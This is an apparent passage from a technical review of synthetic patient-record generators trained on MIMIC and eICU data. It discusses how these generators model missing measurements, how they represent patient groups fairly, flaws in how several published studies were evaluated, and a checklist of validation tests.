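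Many teams also fill the gaps in the real records before training. For example, *FairTabGen* (2025) fills in the missing values in 200 MIMIC-IV records and reduces race to two categories, White and Black, then gives the records to a large language model and prompts it to write more like them. In such a process, Mrs. Harlan, whose doctors never ordered a lactate, would be given an estimated value that looks like a measured one. The synthetic patients would all have lactates, and none would be Asian.

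A generator that produces missing values can still put them in the wrong patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, doctors order a lactate for the 300 who worry them. Of those 300, 20% die, compared with 5% of the others. Suppose a generator learns the right death rate (9.5%) and the right share of missing lactates (70%) but places the gaps at random. Then 9.5% of synthetic patients die whether or not they have a lactate. Each synthetic column matches the real one, but a model trained on the synthetic data would not learn that patients without a lactate are less likely to die.

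### HealthGen: values and gaps from one patient

Bing, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations*, built HealthGen, a different program from HealthGAN, to keep that link. They used data from 34,472 MIMIC-III patients, 70% of them for training, with 104 variables in 15-minute steps over six hours. Most cells in such a table are empty, with heart rate missing from 68% of the time steps and lactate from about 97%.

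HealthGen makes a patient as follows:

1. The user sets an outcome, for example that staff will ventilate the patient between two and six hours after the data end. The user can also set a trait, such as the type of insurance.
2. The program draws 32 random numbers that stand for the patient's general condition.
3. From the condition, the trait and the outcome, a neural network calculates the chance that staff recorded a value in each of the 2,600 cells (25 time points for 104 variables). The program then draws "recorded" or "missing" for each cell.
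4. Other networks use the same information to generate the values, one time point after another.

HealthGen's gaps and values are loosely linked because both depend on the same 32 numbers. If a nurse repeats a blood pressure reading because the last one was low, the extra reading depends on a particular value at a particular moment. HealthGen generates the gaps without using the values, so it can reproduce such a pattern only roughly.

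The gaps in patient records are worth modeling because they can help predict a patient's care. Bing and colleagues trained a model to predict ventilation, using half of the real patients and about half of the variables. It reached an AUROC of 0.811 with the recorded values and the gaps, and 0.796 with the gaps alone.

To judge the generator, they trained a prediction model on synthetic patients, tested it on real ones, and compared its AUROC with that of the same kind of model trained on real patients. The last column of the table gives the best result from three other generators.

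| Treatment to predict | Trained on real patients | Trained on HealthGen's patients | Best other generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | 0.809 | 0.769 | 0.639 |
| Vasopressors | 0.801 | 0.722 | 0.703 |
| Colloid fluids | 0.751 | 0.664 | 0.661 |
| Crystalloid fluids | 0.613 | 0.574 | 0.562 |
| Ventilation through a mask | 0.634 | 0.567 | 0.553 |

HealthGen outperformed the other generators on every task, though its lead on colloid fluids (a drip with large molecules that stay in the bloodstream) was within the uncertainty. Replacing real patients with synthetic ones still lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09. For ventilation, the synthetic patients were less useful than the pattern of missing values in the real data alone had been in the smaller experiment.

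### TimeDiff: turning noise into gaps

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Generation of Privacy-preserving Synthetic Electronic Health Record Time Series*, used a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. It learns to remove noise from data, and can then turn pure noise into a new patient. Their program, TimeDiff, works like this:

1. *Prepare the record.* Fill each missing value with the variable's mean, and keep a second table, the mask, that marks each cell as recorded or missing.
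2. *Add a little noise.* Shrink every value slightly and add a small random number. In the mask, leave each cell alone with probability 1 − *β*, and otherwise replace it with the result of a coin toss.
3. *Repeat* until nothing of the original is left in either table.
4. *Train a neural network* to look at a noisy version and estimate the noise in the values and the original state of the mask.
5. *Generate.* Start with random numbers and coin tosses, and let the network remove the noise step by step.

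The mask needs its own kind of noise because it has only two possible states. With *β* = 0.1 at every step, a cell still has its original state after *n* steps with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ,

which is 95% after one step, 67% after ten and 50% after fifty. On the way back, the program weighs the cell's present state against the network's estimate of the original. Suppose that at step 10 a cell reads "missing", while the network thinks there is an 80% chance that it began as "recorded". The weights for its state at step 9 are

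recorded: 0.05 × (0.387 × 0.8 + 0.306) = 0.031

missing: 0.95 × (0.387 × 0.2 + 0.306) = 0.365.

Here 0.387 is 0.9⁹, the part of the original signal left at step 9, and 0.306 is half of the remainder. The chance that the cell switches to "recorded" is 0.031 / 0.396, or about 8%. It has another chance to switch at every remaining step.

Tian and colleagues tested whether this special treatment of the mask matters. They made two alternative versions that treated the mask as ordinary numbers with ordinary noise, then converted the output to yes or no at the end, either by rounding or by picking the more likely state. They then trained a classifier to tell real from synthetic patients. The table gives the classifier's score, from 0 (guessing) to 0.5 (always right).

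| Mask method | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise, then rounding | 0.355 | 0.121 | 0.030 |
| Ordinary noise, then the likelier state | 0.088 | 0.155 | 0.042 |
| Coin-toss noise (TimeDiff) | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Real patients against other real patients | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

On MIMIC-III, the classifier was right about 86% of the time with rounding and about 53% of the time with TimeDiff, so coin-toss noise makes the records look more real. The difference on eICU is within the margin of error. Tian and colleagues also trained a model on synthetic patients to predict the next measurements of real ones, and here the mask method made little difference. On MIMIC-IV the average errors were 0.433, 0.434 and 0.432. They also used synthetic patients from TimeDiff and from the likelier-state version to train models that predict death in hospital, and report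 that TimeDiff's patients gave better results on real ones. Since the two versions differ only in how they treat the mask, this suggests that coin-toss noise also keeps more of the link between gaps and death.

In another experiment, Tian and colleagues tried to imitate a researcher who can get only 2,000 records. They trained mortality models on 2,000 real patients plus a growing number of synthetic ones, and the AUROC mostly rose or held steady. But TimeDiff had learned from the whole training set, so the synthetic patients carried information from other real patients. The result supports sharing synthetic patients between hospitals, though it doesn't show that a team with only 2,000 records can improve its model by training a generator on them.

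Most of their variables were vital signs, which staff record often, and they left the analysis of patient groups to future work.

### Tests that are mostly missing

Filling gaps with the mean does little harm when gaps are few, but when four cells in five are empty, as with many laboratory tests, the network learns mostly to produce the mean. Mehdizavareh, Santangelo and colleagues adapted TimeDiff to 13 common blood tests from MIMIC-III, in four-hour steps over a week, in *Informative Missingness to Generate Irregular Clinical Time Series* (June 2026). They changed the training so that errors in missing values no longer count. They also gave the network the time since each test was last done, and compared versions with and without this input.

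| | Real | Synthetic, with time since last test | Synthetic, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cells missing | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Distance from the real distribution of values | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The last row averages the 13 tests, and the 0.05 is the distance between two sets of real patients. Giving the generator the time since the last test made its values slightly closer to the real ones, but moved its share of missing values further from the real share.

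In the synthetic data, 26% of cells have a result, compared with 21% in the real data (missing rates of 0.74 and 0.79). Over the 42 steps of a week, a synthetic patient gets about 11 results for each test and a real patient about 9, so the synthetic patients are tested about a quarter more often. A prediction model trained on them that treats frequent testing as a sign of danger would overestimate the risk of real patients. Mehdizavareh and colleagues report that their model underestimates how often values are missing, and they call their results preliminary. They did not train a prediction model on the synthetic patients or give results by patient group.

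A newer generator, EHRDiB, also handles whether a measurement is present separately from its value. Shu, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records*, built and tested it with 245,130 MIMIC-IV hospital visits and records from Duke Health. The median MIMIC-IV visit had 7.8% of the possible measurements. Classifiers trained on the synthetic MIMIC-IV visits to identify ten main diagnoses had an AUROC 0.004 lower than classifiers trained on real visits.

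EHRDiB starts each synthetic visit from part of a real one, which weakens privacy. Shu and colleagues tried to infer from the synthetic records whether a given person had been in the training data. The AUROC of this attack rose from 0.516 to 0.598 as the share of the real visit given to the generator rose from 20% to 50%. A patient from a very small group is probably easier to recognise than the average patient, so teams that generate such patients should run this test on that group separately.

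### Counting who appears

The simplest check on a generator is whether each group keeps its share of the patients. The usual measure is log disparity:

log disparity = log(share in synthetic data / share in real data).

If 8% of real patients and 6% of synthetic patients are Black, the log ratio of the synthetic share to the real share is log(0.06 / 0.08) = −0.29. Zero means equal shares. By the common convention, a group is adequately represented between log(0.9) = −0.11 and +0.11, and highly under-represented below log(0.8) = −0.22. Black patients are therefore highly under-represented in this example.

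Bhanot and colleagues, who brought the measure from clinical trials to synthetic health data, used odds instead of shares. This hardly changes the result for small groups (−0.31 with odds, −0.29 with shares) but changes it a lot for large ones. If the share of White patients rises from 71% to 78%, the measure is 0.09 with shares, which is classed as adequate, and 0.37 with odds, which is classed as highly over-represented. Results from two studies are comparable only if both use the same version.

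Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, used the version with shares on three GANs trained on MIMIC-III, and then tried to correct the imbalance:

1. Find every combination of sex, race and age group with fewer than 150 real patients.
2. Generate synthetic patients for each until it has 150.
3. Keep only those that pass two filters. One removes patients unlike any in the real data. The other rejects a whole batch if a classifier can tell it from real patients too easily.
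4. Add these patients to the real data, train the generator again on the enlarged data, and compare its output with the original shares.

| Generator | Highly under-represented groups | Highly over-represented groups | Adequately represented groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 25 → 12 | 17 → 14 | 31 → 44 |
| HealthGAN | 24 → 13 | 26 → 15 | 25 → 47 (or 38) |
| CTGAN | 21 → 16 | 32 → 26 | 22 → 31 |

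Salarian and colleagues give two different counts for HealthGAN, 47 in one place and 38 in another. Since 47 is more than the 40 possible combinations of sex, race and age group, the counts must also separate patients who died from survivors, which makes 80 combinations.

All three generators improved, but even a perfect generator would often fail this measure. If a group should have 40 synthetic patients, chance alone puts the count outside the adequate range about half the time and in one of the "highly" categories about one time in seven. The table also compares each group with its original share of patients, which the correction changes. Raising a group from 50 to 150 patients triples its share, so a generator that reproduced the enlarged data faithfully would get a log disparity of log(3) = 1.1 and count as a failure.

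To make the extra patients with MedGAN and HealthGAN, the team trained a separate generator on each small group, in some cases on far fewer than 150 people. A generator that copied those people would pass both filters.

The description of the cohort also has errors. Salarian and colleagues give an in-hospital death rate of 40.57%, while Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, found that 8.13% of their MIMIC-III patients died in the ICU. Deaths elsewhere in the hospital cannot explain a gap of that size. The 40.57% may count everyone with a recorded date of death, including people who died years after discharge. Elsewhere, Salarian and colleagues describe the outcome as death within 30 days, which would not reach 40% either. If the label is wrong, the groups of "patients who died" in their results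 do not match either definition.

The paper also reports excluding patients whose race staff could not obtain or left blank, yet 15.22% of the final cohort is of "Unknown" race. The text gives the share of Hispanic patients as 3.26%, but the cohort table has no Hispanic category, so they are probably counted under "Other". The combinations that the method tops up therefore include unknown-race groups but no separate Hispanic groups. This does not affect how log disparity is calculated, but it limits what the result means for any particular group of patients.

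Matching shares is only a first step in checking a synthetic patient generator. Salarian and colleagues left training a prediction model on their synthetic patients to future work.

### Adding synthetic patients to help one group

Bing and colleagues looked for tasks on which a model trained on real MIMIC-III patients did much worse for one group, and found one in the prediction of colloid fluids. Among patients with "Government" insurance, the AUROC was below 0.5, worse than guessing. They used HealthGen to generate synthetic patients until every insurance type had as many patients as the largest, then retrained the model on the real and synthetic patients together. The AUROC rose significantly for the Government group and did not fall for any other group.

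This result depends on very few patients. The cohort had 1,050 Government patients, and 15% of all patients went into the test set, so about 158 Government patients would be in it. Only 0.95% of the cohort received colloids. If the rate was similar among Government patients, one or two of those in the test set received them. With a single such patient, the AUROC is the share of the other Government patients whom the model ranks lower, so ranking that one patient higher could raise it from 0.4 to 0.8.

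Bing and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the synthetic patients 30 times while keeping the real test patients the same. Their p-values therefore show that the gain was not an accident of the synthetic sample, but not that it would hold for other Government patients.

Training data were also scarce, with roughly 735 Government patients, perhaps seven of whom received colloids. HealthGen had to add about 12,000 synthetic Government patients to match Medicare, the largest group. Most of the variation among those 12,000 must come from patterns in patients from other groups.

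The experiment on vasopressors is better evidence. About 10% of the cohort received these drugs, so the test set would include about 16 Government patients who did. The two smallest insurance groups again improved, though the Government group had started only slightly behind the others. Bing and colleagues compared HealthGen with the real data alone and with other generators, so their results don't show whether giving each real Government patient a weight of about 17 would have worked as well.

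HealthGen helped only when the model did clearly worse for one group and already did reasonably well for the others. Its developers also expect it to reproduce biases linked to anything the user does not set.

### Testing models on synthetic patients

Ibrahim and colleagues instead use synthetic patients to measure how well an existing model works in small groups. They divided patients into 32 groups using four age bands, two sexes and four ethnic categories. Some of these groups have too few real patients for a reliable AUROC, so they propose generating a large synthetic group and testing the model on that.

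Enhanced TimeAutoDiff generates synthetic patients by compressing each patient's record into a short code and running a diffusion process on the codes. It adds penalties that push the synthetic patients towards the real distribution. The study used 38,129 patients from MIMIC-III and 113,380 from eICU, and predicted death in the ICU and stays of more than three days from four vital signs and the gaps in those measurements.

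1. They trained the generator on 45% of the patients (set A) and the prediction model on another 45% (set B).
2. They divided each group's patients *in set A* into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
3. They treated the model's AUROC on the large part as the truth.
4. They measured how far the AUROC on the small part was from this truth, and how far the AUROC on a synthetic group was from it.

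| Task | Average error, small real group | Average error, synthetic group | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, MIMIC-III | 0.142 | 0.081 | 43% |
| Long stay, MIMIC-III | 0.067 | 0.042 | 37% |
| Death, eICU | 0.075 | 0.050 | 33% |
| Long stay, eICU | 0.044 | 0.028 | 36% |

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a cut of up to 50%, and report that the synthetic group came closer to the truth than the small real group in 72% to 84% of the groups. Their percentages are all multiples of four, which fits 25 groups rather than 32, so some groups may have been left out of the count.

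The problem is in steps 1 and 2. The generator was trained on the whole group, including the 80% of patients used to calculate the true value. Its estimate is compared with one from the small real group, which contains only the other 20%.

A rough calculation gives the size of this advantage. Replace the generator with a program that has learned nothing and only picks real patients from set A at random, with repeats. Let the group have *n* patients in set A, and let *σ*² be the variance of the model's result from one patient to the next. The variance of the difference between the small real group and the truth is

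*σ*²/(0.2*n*) + *σ*²/(0.8*n*) = 6.25 *σ*²/*n*.

The copying program draws 0.8*n* patients, which adds a variance of 1.25 *σ*²/*n*. The whole group also differs a little from the 80% that sets the truth, which adds 0.25 *σ*²/*n*. The total is 1.5 *σ*²/*n*, and the typical error shrinks by a factor of

√(1.5 / 6.25) ≈ 0.49.

Copying patients at random would thus cut the error by about half, more than the generator did on any of the four tasks. The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for AUROC, especially in groups with few deaths. Still, the published reductions are what one would expect from access to the answers, so they are not evidence that the generator adds anything to the real patients.

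The ground truth is uncertain for the groups that matter most. Set A of MIMIC-III has about 17,200 patients. If 2.4% are Asian, as in the HealthGen cohort, each of the eight Asian groups has about 50 patients. The 80% of each group used to define the ground truth then includes about three deaths, and the small real group includes fewer than one death on average.

A fair version of the test would train the generator without the patients used to measure the model's true performance. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) came closer to this with an earlier framework, 3S Testing. They trained the generator only on the real test set that a team would have anyway, then compared the performance estimate from synthetic patients with the estimate from those same real patients. They found that synthetic test sets gave more accurate estimates for small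 groups, although they acknowledge that the process adds no new information. The estimates can still improve because the generator learns general patterns from all the patients and applies them to the small group, which reduces noise.

Borrowing from other patients helps when the small group resembles them. A fairness test, however, looks for groups that differ. Suppose a model misses 50% of deaths among a hospital's Asian patients and 20% among everyone else, and a generator with few Asian examples takes 80% of its picture of them from the others. The synthetic test set would then show a rate of about

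0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%,

and most of the gap would disappear. Thousands of synthetic patients would also give the 26% a very narrow margin of error. With 3,000 synthetic deaths the usual formula gives less than two points either way, even if only three real Asian patients died. To indicate how uncertain the generator is, van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and report how much their estimates vary, which is better than trusting the number of synthetic patients.

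### Checks to run

All the checks below require real patients the generator has never seen, so a team has to set those patients aside before training anything.

1. *Shares by group.* Calculate log disparity for each group and for combinations such as older Black women, separately for patients who died and survivors. Give the counts too, and generate several synthetic datasets to see how much the shares vary by chance.
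2. *Missingness by group.* Compare how often each vital sign and test has a value, and how many values each patient has, in real and synthetic members of the same group. Then check the link with illness by training a model on synthetic gaps alone and testing it on real patients. Bing and colleagues did this for ventilation. Real gaps gave an AUROC of 0.796, and the gaps from the best method they tried gave 0.756 when it learned from gaps alone.
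3. *Known relationships by group.* At the same oximeter reading, for example, real Black patients had dangerously low oxygen more often than White patients did. A generator that has lost this difference will give both groups about the same rate.
4. *Training on synthetic patients and testing on real ones, by group.* Report missed deaths and calibration as well as AUROC, next to the results of a model trained on the real patients. If the purpose is to help a small group, also compare with a model that gives the group's real patients more weight. Where the group has only a few real deaths, the check cannot settle the matter, and the report should include the number.
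5. *A test at another hospital.* Train one model on the real MIMIC-IV patients and one on the synthetic patients made from them, and test both on eICU. If the synthetic version loses more in the move, the generator has probably exaggerated something local. Bing and colleagues name the lack of such a test as a limit of their own study.

### Patients the database never contained

The information in a synthetic patient comes from the training records and the assumptions built into the generator. If two different populations would produce exactly the same database, a generator trained on that database produces the same synthetic patients in both cases, so researchers cannot use its output to distinguish the populations.

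The file would be the same whatever the true lactate values of the untested patients were. A generator trained on it can produce 100,000 patients with lactates, but their average will reflect the assumption built into the generator about the untested patients.

The same holds for people who never entered the database. HealthGen's cohort includes only patients who stayed at least 12 hours, so it has no example of someone who dies in the third hour. MIMIC has no frequent vital signs for pneumonia patients who went to a ward, and no records from a district hospital in Malawi. If a user requests a combination of traits that is rare or absent in the training data, a generator will usually still return a complete, plausible record. Nothing in that record shows that the generator had few or no similar patients to learn from. Bing and colleagues warn that HealthGen cannot be expected to produce patients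 who differ too much from those in its training data.

One proposal is to train a generator on records from several hospitals at once, without moving the records out of any hospital. This could widen the range of patients the generator can produce, because it would learn from more kinds of real patients.
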